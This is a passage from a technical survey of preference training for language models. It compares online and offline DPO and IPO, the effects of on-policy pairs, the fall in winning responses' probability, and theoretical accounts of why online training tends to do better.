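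Closeness to the SFT policy made the most consistent difference. The middle two rows both have a large contrast, but only the pairs that include an SFT response led to a solid improvement, even though their responses were worse overall. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the pairs being partly on-policy at the start of training, which lets the policy take at least one good step, as it would at the start of an online run. In the example above, training on a pair in which A beats the mediocre response would lower the probability of the mediocre response, which the policy writes 98% of the time.

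These comparisons do not separate the properties completely, because responses further from the SFT policy are also higher in quality. The closer dataset gave better results despite its lower quality, which strengthens the evidence that closeness helps. But this overlap weakens the evidence that quality doesn't help, since better responses might help a great deal if the SFT policy could still plausibly write them. Contrast is also only roughly matched in the middle rows, because a policy may improve more in its first 800 steps than in the next 3,200.

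### One batch from the model itself

Developers who want to avoid online training can have the model write one batch of response pairs before training starts. This imitates the first stage of an online run, when the policy has hardly changed. They can also raise the quality of the responses without losing closeness to the policy by sampling several and choosing among them.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this approach to train a family of Japanese language models. Each SFT model wrote four responses per prompt, and a larger model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The developers dropped safety pairs if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer a certain length.

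Whether such a batch beats an existing dataset seems to depend on how good the model already is. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of a model's own responses with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models. The same preference model ranked both. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers and adjusts for length.

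| Model | Own responses beat UltraFeedback's | Before training | After UltraFeedback pairs | After own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 40% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on UltraFeedback | 66% | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from pairs of its own responses as from outside responses, while Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own. Zephyr needed the outside responses first and then gained much more from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs varied responses from elsewhere because it rarely writes a good response for the ranking to reinforce.

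The second column gives developers a simple way to choose training pairs: check whether a judge prefers the model's responses to the dataset's. (The printed formula for this score gives the share of comparisons won by the dataset's responses instead, but the results fit only the reading used here.) The rule failed once in the main experiments. After a round of training on its own pairs, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons against UltraFeedback's responses but still gained more from training on UltraFeedback.

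Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the second round, training on these pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own pairs. Each set came from a single model, so the larger gain looks like a benefit of using responses closer to the model being trained. But without the length adjustment, the two policies had almost identical win rates, at 37.0% and 36.9%.

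Tajwar and colleagues had reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that on-policy responses matter most when the reference policy seldom produces good responses. In one of their tasks, training on more recently sampled responses gave better results when the reward was highest for the shortest responses. This made little difference when the reward was highest for responses of about average length. The two findings are compatible if repeated sampling lets a policy gradually reach unlikely responses, while a single batch from a weak model contains too few of them.

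### A task-dependent benefit

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, directly tested the single-batch approach by changing only the source of the responses and keeping the DPO loss, prompts and scoring model the same. With UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.4% to 27.3% after training on its own response pairs and to 27.9% after training on the dataset's pairs.

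Although the overall results were nearly tied, the model's own pairs did better on mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, and worse on creative writing and personal recommendations, by about 3 points each. Li and Khashabi suggest that open-ended tasks benefit from the greater variety in other models' responses. Tang and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since the gap between online and offline training was small on Chatbot Arena's general conversations.

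Training on an equal mixture of the two kinds of pairs worked best. Averaged over two datasets, it beat training on either kind alone by about 6 points for the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, an open model, and by about 3 points for Llama.

The Llama result is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that a very similar model gained three times as much from its own pairs, on the same dataset and benchmark. The studies used different judges and model versions, but neither study shows that these differences explain the conflicting results. A developer should therefore compare both kinds of pairs on the tasks that matter before assuming that the model's own will be better.

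### Good winners or a clear contrast

Later studies disagree more sharply about the effects of quality and contrast. Pan and colleagues sorted the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five quality levels and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on different combinations. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they kept the best response as the preferred one and changed the rejected response.

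Improving the winner also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. Better winners added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed about the same, while widening the gap with the same winners added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They also mixed in pairs whose losers came from the model itself. Making these 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the winners were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. On-policy responses therefore seem to add to the benefit of good winners but not to make up for poor ones.

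Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that winning responses may not need to be good. They trained a Tülu 3 model on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 models, always treating the larger model's response as the winner. Pairs from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference dataset, which used much stronger models to write and rank the responses, raised the same model's score to 63.0.

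A separate experiment shows how DPO can take a policy beyond its training examples. Geng and colleagues started with a Llama model that wrote about 6 bold section headings per response, and trained it on pairs in which the winner had three headings and the loser two. After DPO, the model wrote 81. It had learned to add headings because the winner had more than the loser, and it went far past the winner's three. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings instead reduced the number to 4.4.

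Geng and colleagues then tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance improved as the quality gap grew, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. This helps explain why Pan and colleagues saw little benefit from worse losers, as their gaps may already have been wide enough. The studies still conflict over the winners. Geng and colleagues found that better winners helped little once they were about as good as the model's own responses, while Pan and colleagues saw gains up to the highest quality level. Both findings could hold if the winners at Pan and colleagues' lower levels were worse than Tülu 3's own responses.

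Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the winners came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the losers from the 32-billion or 14-billion one, so even the losers were much better than the model's own responses. Tang and colleagues' step-4,000 pairs failed in a very similar way. Geng and colleagues found that the probabilities of both winners and losers fell during training, and they suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

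### When the model's own responses always lose

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also trained the Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO. On a scale from 0 to 9, preferred responses that scored at least 8 worked best, as did gaps of 2 or 3 points between the two responses in a pair. Larger gaps lowered average performance by 5.4 points. Pairs that combined a response from the model with one from another model did better than pairs from either source alone.

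Which of the two usually won mattered a great deal. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 16.9 on them.

| Winner | Loser | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 29.4 |
| Always the model's own | Always another model's | 23.4 |
| Always another model's | Always the model's own | 15.9 |

He and colleagues suggest that when responses from one source are always preferred, the model learns to recognise the source instead of what makes a response good. In the bottom row, training also keeps making the model less likely to write in its own style.

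Pan and colleagues used the same arrangement as the bottom row, with fixed winners from elsewhere and losers from the model itself, and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.7% to 37.6%. But their losers came from the current policy throughout training. The gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so when β is small, the updates that lower the probability of fresh losers largely cancel out, leaving something close to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. Fine-tuning on the same winners did almost as well, at 35.8%. With a fixed set of losers, the cancellation stops once the policy has changed, which probably explains much of the collapse that He and colleagues saw.

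The pairs Tang and colleagues built from SFT and step-800 policy responses carry some of the same risk, because the SFT response presumably lost most of the time. These pairs still worked about as well as the original ones. The step-800 policy was the SFT policy after only 800 steps of training, so its responses would have been harder to recognise by style than those of an unrelated model.

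## Why accuracy at ranking pairs does not predict better responses

Tang and colleagues' third hypothesis is that the proxy preference model ranks pairs more accurately than an offline policy trained on the same pairs, and that this difference explains part of the performance gap.

### Using a policy as a classifier

A policy trained with a direct loss can classify pairs of responses as well as generate responses. The margin of one response over another can be calculated without knowing which of them won. If the margin is positive, the policy ranks the first response higher, and if it is negative, the second. The policy's accuracy is the share of pairs on which this ranking agrees with the golden model's. Before the first update, every margin is zero, so the policy ranks neither response higher.

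### The preference model is more accurate

The proxy preference models reached an accuracy of about 70–90% in training, depending on the task. Offline policies of the same size rose from chance to about 60–70%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the preference models did better because they read both responses together and only have to output one number. A policy can rank a pair only through the probabilities it gives to two whole responses, which may be harder to fit and may generalise less well. They acknowledge that a reward model that scored each response separately would have been a closer comparison.

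The researchers also tested the models on pairs from an online run, using 64 pairs from near each of ten checkpoints. The proxy was generally much more accurate than the online or the offline policy, but its accuracy fell during the run as the responses became less like its training pairs. This helps explain over-optimisation in online training, because the policy learns from increasingly inaccurate rankings. With 64 pairs, each estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single value.

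### More accurate policies did not write better responses

Online policies ranked slightly under 50% of the original pairs correctly, clearly worse than offline policies, but still wrote better responses. With 256 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so the online policies' accuracy may have been at chance. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

Tang and colleagues conclude that making a policy more accurate, for instance with a different loss or a larger model, is unlikely to improve its responses much. Their evidence is narrower, since it shows only that accuracy did not track response quality during training in one online and one offline run with default settings. They did not deliberately make a policy more accurate and then measure the quality of its responses.

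Online training doesn't aim at accuracy on any fixed set of pairs. After each batch, the policy writes somewhat different responses, and it trains on those next. By the end of a run, it may seldom write anything like the original pairs, and how it ranks responses it no longer writes hardly affects its output. These results therefore don't show that accurate ranking makes a policy write worse.

More surprisingly, no policy ranked its own responses significantly better than chance, even after online training. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the exact solution to the offline IPO problem would rank every pair correctly, because a better response wins more often against the dataset's responses and therefore has a higher log-ratio. Tang and colleagues infer that all their policies were far from optimal.

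A policy can still improve a great deal without this ability. Suppose each pair has one response from the trained policy, π, and one from the SFT policy, π_ref. The average margin in favour of the trained policy's response is KL(π, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π), which is positive whenever the two policies differ. The trained policy therefore favours its own responses over the SFT policy's on average, and after successful online training its responses usually are better. It has learned to stop writing many of the SFT policy's worse responses, even if it cannot rank the responses it still writes.

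### Independent tests

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy differently. They counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the winner a higher probability than the loser, without dividing by the reference policy's probabilities. They consider this measure more relevant in practice because users receive responses sampled from the policy itself.

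Most preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one dataset, four open models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored 40–42%, or 53–54% after an adjustment for response length. With a typical penalty strength, a policy that solved its training objective exactly would have scored over 90% without the adjustment.

Much of the difficulty in ranking pairs correctly comes from the reference model. If it gives the loser a log-probability 10 higher than the winner's, training must raise the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by more than 10 to correct the ranking. In IPO with β = 0.1, the target for this increase is only 5, so the loss can reach zero while the loser is still about 150 times as probable as the winner. DPO has no such target, but in a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of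 the reference model's wrong rankings when its validation loss was lowest.

Chen and colleagues also compared accuracy with win rate as judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in training. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so a developer checking it would not have seen that the responses were getting worse.

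This pattern may explain why Tang and colleagues found so little correlation between accuracy and win rate. If win rate rises and then falls while accuracy keeps rising, their correlation over the whole run can be close to zero. The two studies measured accuracy differently, though, so neither directly replicates the other.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, online training produced better policies when the separate judge agreed with people more often. But the judges came from one model family, so the more accurate ones were also larger and may have been better in other ways.

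Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested a more varied set of reward models. They trained four language models, each with 13 different reward models, and used another reward model to measure true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring some probably harmless mistakes usually made accuracy a better predictor, but the correlation still stayed below 0.4.

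One reason is that an error matters only if it changes what the policy learns to write. Shang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that errors about very improbable responses have almost no effect, and that some errors speed up learning. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response started out much more probable than the best one, training on the correct rewards made the policy concentrate on the mediocre response and stall. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 let the policy move straight to the best one. The proxy's higher accuracy in Tang and colleagues' experiment is therefore not enough to explain why online training worked better.

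### How a policy can rank a pair correctly and still get worse

The margin measures only how two probabilities have changed relative to each other. Suppose a policy starts by writing a winning response 10% of the time, a losing response 10% of the time and other responses the remaining 80%. Training then reduces the winner's probability to 0.02 and the loser's to 0.001. The margin is

log(0.02/0.10) − log(0.001/0.10) = −1.6 + 4.6 = 3.0

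The policy now ranks the pair correctly, with the winner 20 times as probable as the loser. But the winner is one-fifth as probable as before, and nearly 18 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody ranked.

The table compares response quality in three outcomes with the same margin, assuming the winner scores 7, the loser scores 3 and the other responses average 5.

| Outcome | Winner | Loser | Others | Margin | Average quality |
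|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Winner gains what the loser gives up | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.800 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Both fall, and all other responses gain equally | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Both fall, and responses with a score of 2 gain | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The policy has perfect accuracy on this pair in all three outcomes. The loss is also the same in all three, at about 4 for IPO and about 0.55 for DPO with β = 0.1. Neither accuracy nor loss shows whether the policy has improved. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the same point by mapping the DPO loss across winner and loser probabilities. The loss is lowest where the loser's probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the winner's.

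### Winning responses become less likely

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the log-probability of the original winning responses fell in every kind of training, and fell most in offline training. This undermines the comparison with supervised fine-tuning that motivated their second hypothesis. Offline training still improved the policy, but less directly, by moving probability to responses outside the dataset.

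Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had reported the fall in winners' probability under DPO a few months earlier, in *Smaug* (2024). They proposed adding a penalty that applies when a winner becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy.

*From r to Q* (2024) explains why some of the fall is unavoidable. The average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses that the reference policy writes is −KL(π_ref, π), which can never be positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses before preference training. If it has learned to write responses just like them, any movement away from it must lower the winners' average log-probability.

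Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on both responses in each pair, so for them the average over winners and losers together should fall by KL(π_ref, π). The winners are above that average by half the mean margin, which gives

average change in a winner's log-probability ≈ mean margin/2 − KL(π_ref, π)

A drop in the probability of winning responses is therefore not always a bad sign, because an online policy that replaces its early responses with better ones also makes the early winners less probable. But the offline policies ranked these pairs better and so probably had larger margins between winners and losers, which should have kept the winners more probable. Their winners still lost the most probability, which suggests that offline training took much more probability away from the kinds of responses the SFT policy produced than online training did.

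The formula is only approximate, because fine-tuning never reproduces a dataset's distribution exactly. Training can also make the winning responses more probable. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made both winners and losers less probable when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. When they trained the larger Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, it made the winners more probable and the losers less probable. They suggest that the paired responses in UltraFeedback are easier to tell apart because they often come from models of different ability. In a small simulated problem, IPO raised the winners' probability when there were few prompts but lowered it when there were many.

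According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO update tends to make a response more probable only if the response wins more often than the current policy's margins predict. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons can therefore become less probable if those margins predict a win rate of 80%.

### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

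In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to the fall in winners' probability. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Catastrophic cases, in which probability shifts from the preferred answer to its opposite, occurred even in training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When researchers trained the OLMo-1B model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. Neither conflicting examples nor long responses can have caused this, because the training contained neither.

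Razin and colleagues' explanation is that similar responses have similar internal representations, so training acts mainly on the differences between them. For example, a model might place words on a single scale of agreement, with "Never" at −4, "No" at −3 and "Yes" at +3. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it towards agreement, because −3 is higher on the scale than −4. "Yes" therefore gains most, while "No" loses slightly less than "Never". Real models use thousands of dimensions, but the researchers prove that the same kind of comparison determines which words gain most.

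Pal and colleagues had linked the fall in preferred responses' probability to pairs whose wording differs only slightly. Razin and colleagues tested this on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs and found that the number of edits separating two responses did not predict the fall. A similarity score based on the model's internal representations ordered the sets correctly for every model, with preferred responses losing probability in the most similar pairs and gaining it in the least similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the fall also occurs on test data.

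### Why on-policy responses reduce the problem

A losing response from another model is often one the policy would almost never write. Lowering the probability of such a response causes the strongest squeezing effect, the shift of probability, described earlier, to the most likely words. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked a range of responses during offline DPO and found that none became more probable, not even close variants of the winners. They suggest that the squeezing effect may be why some models repeat phrases after DPO. An on-policy loser is a response the policy would actually write, so lowering its probability removes a real fault and causes less squeezing.

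Training on fresh responses also helps correct the policy when the freed probability goes to poor responses. In the last row of the table above, about 18% of the policy's responses are newly favoured poor ones. If the policy writes two new responses to the prompt, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will be one of these. The judge can then rank it below a better response, and the next update makes it less probable. An offline dataset that lacks these poor responses doesn't provide this correction, however long training continues.

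Developers can weaken the squeezing effect without sampling online. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes fine-tuning on both the winning and losing responses before DPO, so that the losing responses are no longer improbable. This slowed the fall in other responses' probabilities. It is probably only a partial remedy, since Tang and colleagues had also fine-tuned on both responses and still saw the winning responses' probabilities fall steeply offline. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser to limit movement in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

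Preference training can make a model's responses worse even when the model wrote the pairs itself. In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop, as did training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models.

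In that experiment, the model generated its pairs only once, before training. With continued sampling, the judge would have ranked the harmful responses below refusals as they appeared, which might have stopped the decline. But displacement also occurs in methods that sample throughout training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained little probability under GRPO, and sometimes lost it.

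*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the damage in GRPO to incorrect responses to which the model assigns low probability and to those that closely resemble correct ones. On-policy sampling makes low-probability rejected responses rarer, but it may make rejected responses that closely resemble the preferred ones more common, since the same policy writes both.

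## Theoretical explanations of the online advantage

The DeepMind experiments suggest that training works best on responses close to those the policy currently generates. They don't explain why this should matter when the judge was trained on the same pairs that offline training uses. In most theoretical explanations, researchers start from a case where online training has no advantage and ask which of its assumptions fails in practice.

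### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that two-stage training (a reward model, then reinforcement learning) and DPO give the same result under three assumptions:

1. Each stage of training finds the exact optimum of its objective.
2. Reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards. A policy expresses the reward β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].
3. The model in use can represent the policies that would be best if there were no limits on the model.

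The proof starts with fitting a reward model, which means finding the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. DPO applies the same criterion to the same set of rewards, so it finds the same reward, written as a policy. Reinforcement learning then optimizes a policy for that reward, and the best such policy is the one DPO has already found. This holds regardless of the number of pairs or the variety of their responses. If several rewards fit the pairs equally well, both methods have the same set of possible results.

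The theorem doesn't cover IPO, whose online version aims at a Nash equilibrium instead of the offline optimum.

### Responses missing from the dataset

*The Importance of Online Data* shows how online and offline training can give different results when the dataset leaves out some responses. The analysis assumes that the reference policy generated the dataset. Global coverage means that no policy gives any response more than M times the probability the reference policy gives it. Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/M. Local coverage applies the same limit of M times only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

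Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. With global coverage, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times M√ε. Two-stage training has a bound of the same form, but with the M for local coverage, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Suppose the reference policy generates responses A and B half the time each and never generates D, and the best policy generates A 80% of the time and B 20%. A DPO policy that generates A 79% of the time, B 19.75% and D 1.25% has the right margin between A and B. But its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because the reference policy never generates D, so its penalised reward is minus infinity. A real language model gives every response some probability, which makes the penalty finite but possibly very large.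 The paper proves a similar result for IPO.

Two-stage training avoids this problem if the reward model's outputs stay within a fixed range, from −R to R. Reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on responses the policy generates, and the trained policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy. The reference policy has no penalty and an average reward of at least −R. The trained policy's average reward is at most R, so its KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. A DPO policy's implicit reward has no such limit, so the second assumption of the equivalence theorem fails.

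This analysis led to hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on the offline pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the policy. No judge ranks the fresh responses, so any improvement must come from better control of the KL divergence. The table shows results on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
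|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still had lower win rates than PPO had in earlier work with a similar setup, so controlling the KL divergence probably accounts for only part of the online advantage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, 2026) indirectly supports this role for KL control. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to solve a new task with a policy close to the original model in KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can reach a solution arbitrarily far away.

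A policy can also improve when probability moves to responses missing from the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with three responses, in which the second lies halfway between the other two in the model's internal features. The dataset contains only the first two. If it ranks the second above the first and the policy starts with equal probabilities, training until the log-probabilities of those two differ by 2 gives the three responses probabilities of about 2%, 12% and 87%. The preferred response becomes less probable, but most of the probability goes to the third, which is even better if quality keeps rising in the same direction. Without shared features, the model has no tendency to move probability towards better responses outside the dataset.

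The theory doesn't conflict with the shuffling experiment, in which Tang and colleagues found that an online run's own pairs worked less well when shuffled and used for offline training. The theorem concerns the worst case, where a policy trained without global coverage can fit the data well and still be very bad. It doesn't imply that adding variety to a particular dataset will make offline training match online training. Neither dataset comes close to global coverage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so M would have to be at least that large. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which of the two datasets works better, and it can't explain an effect of order, because shuffling leaves the set of responses unchanged.

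The theory fits better with the poor results from pairs generated by the final online policy. Those pairs lacked most of the responses that the SFT policy tended to generate.

### Moving probability faster

Tajwar and colleagues question the assumption of perfect optimisation. They argue that all the usual methods would find the same policy given full coverage and unlimited computing power, but that in practice performance depends on how efficiently a method moves probability to good responses. They sort methods by whether the policy writes new responses during training and whether the loss lowers the probability of some responses. DPO and IPO lower the probability of some responses but use no new ones. Repeatedly fine-tuning on the policy's best responses uses new responses but does not lower the probability of any, and PPO does both. Methods with either property generally did better than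 maximum likelihood on a fixed set of good responses, and methods with both did better still.

The theoretical explanation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If π* is the best policy, maximum likelihood on its responses minimises KL(π*, π), which is large when the policy gives any good response too little probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π, π*), which is large when the policy produces bad responses. Suppose π* assigns 49.5% probability to each of two good responses, A and B, and 1% to a bad response, D. The current policy assigns them 30%, 5% and 65%, respectively. One gradient step of size 1 would change the scores that determine these probabilities as follows.

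| Quantity to minimise | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π*, π) | +0.20 | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| KL(π, π*) | +0.88 | +0.24 | −1.12 |

Maximum likelihood training focuses most on B, the good response that the policy produces least often. Reinforcement learning focuses on A, which the policy already produces fairly often, and reduces the probability of D nearly twice as fast. With reinforcement learning, the policy improves sooner, but its responses may become less varied.

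According to Tajwar and colleagues, on-policy data adds little when the best responses are already likely under the reference policy, so supervised training on good offline responses may be enough. On-policy sampling generally helps when the best responses are unlikely, as in their test that rewarded the shortest responses. They also expect lowering the probability of bad responses to help when the preference data is far from the reference policy's own outputs. The pairs from DeepMind's final online policy fit this description, but IPO achieved little with them even though its loss lowers the probability of the rejected responses.

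Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how many comparisons repeated sampling could save. Each batch moves the policy closer to the best policy, which makes the next batch of responses more informative. This improvement starts only if batches reach a certain size, N, which depends on how well policies near the starting one cover the best policy. Online DPO then needs about N × log(1/ε) comparisons to come within an error of ε. In the worst case, offline training on the starting policy's responses needs at least about N/ε². For an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, N is multiplied by 2.3 online and by 100 offline.

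These rates apply to simplified policies and to preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. More importantly, Kim and colleagues assume that every new pair is labeled according to the true preferences, so their online learner keeps receiving new information. This resembles training in which people or a strong annotator rank each batch, but in Tang and colleagues' experiment, a proxy trained on the original pairs did all the ranking. The offline bound also covers only responses from the starting policy, so it doesn't explain why IPO performed so poorly when trained on shuffled pairs, many of which came from later policies.

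Kim and colleagues also show that constant resampling may not be necessary. Their method converges in two rounds when it uses a sampling scheme designed before training to cover the model's features well.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues tried to reproduce the conditions of their equivalence theorem in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with offline and online DPO. For offline DPO, they used 92,900 human-ranked pairs. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and paired the reward model's highest-ranked summary with its lowest-ranked. They used the same hyperparameters and number of training steps for both methods.

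To save computation, Swamy and colleagues sampled all the summaries once, before training. Their online arm therefore trained on a single batch of the model's own responses, which was much less fresh than the data in the DeepMind runs. The table shows how often, in their results, GPT-4o preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
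|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the same SFT model, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points. Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations.

One proposed explanation was that extra samples make optimisation easier even if they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online arm raised the win rate by only about half a point at either size. Another explanation was that online training controls the KL divergence better. The researchers accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, partly because adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close it. SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy,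 also does well on several benchmarks. In the researchers' own experiment, the online arm outperformed the offline arm even though it sampled its responses before training and so had no fresh ones on which to control the KL divergence.

Swamy and colleagues also considered whether reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, they replaced the human-ranked pairs with pairs that the 1.4-billion-parameter SFT policy wrote and GPT-4o ranked. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, online DPO from the SFT policy 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline policy 65.2%. They emphasise the last figure because online training still helped when all the data came from one narrow source.

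The first two figures, however, support Tang and colleagues' argument that the source of the responses matters. Once the offline pairs also came from the SFT policy, the advantage of online DPO from the same starting point shrank from about 6 points to 2, which is close to the sampling error with 600 test prompts. A large gain appeared only when an improved policy generated new responses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the policy that reached 65.2% had also been trained for longer than the offline one.

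Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing. A reward model assesses a finished response, while a policy has to choose each word by considering what might follow. Suppose only the second word of a response affects the reward, which is 1 if that word is good and 0 otherwise. The reference policy starts with a or b equally often, then writes a good second word 90% of the time after a and 10% of the time after b. A reward model can ignore the first word. With β = 0.5, however, the best policy starts with a about 80% of the time, so a policy trained directly on the pairs must also learn how each first word affects the second.

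Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complex ones. Training a reward model therefore finds a fairly simple reward, and the reinforcement learning stage then returns a policy that is optimal for it. Offline training searches among all policies, including the many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result as two-stage training if its search were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The only practical way they know to impose this restriction is to train the reward model first.

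There is some evidence that judging summaries is simple. When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries from a policy, one with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion. Using a larger policy improved the results. Reward models also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than policies trained on the same data, much as in the DeepMind experiments.

If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. A round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. The reward model wasn't given the reference, so it would have had to memorise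 it to judge perfectly. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. A post has relatively few sensible two-word summaries, so a dataset can cover most of them. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict a score that depends on hidden text, and online training is unlikely to help when the model scoring its outputs is unreliable, as Guo and colleagues' experiments with small annotators had already shown.

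This explanation does not easily account for the shuffling experiment. The online and shuffled runs used the same labels from the same proxy, so both could benefit from whatever was easy for the proxy to learn. The online advantage may require an easily learned judge, but that alone would not explain why the order of the responses mattered, unless the order also affected how well the policy learned from that judge.

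### When a model is too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine models that can't represent the true reward or the best policy, which they call mis-specified. The table shows which method gives the better policy with unlimited data and exact optimisation. RLHF here means the two-stage method.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Result |
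|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

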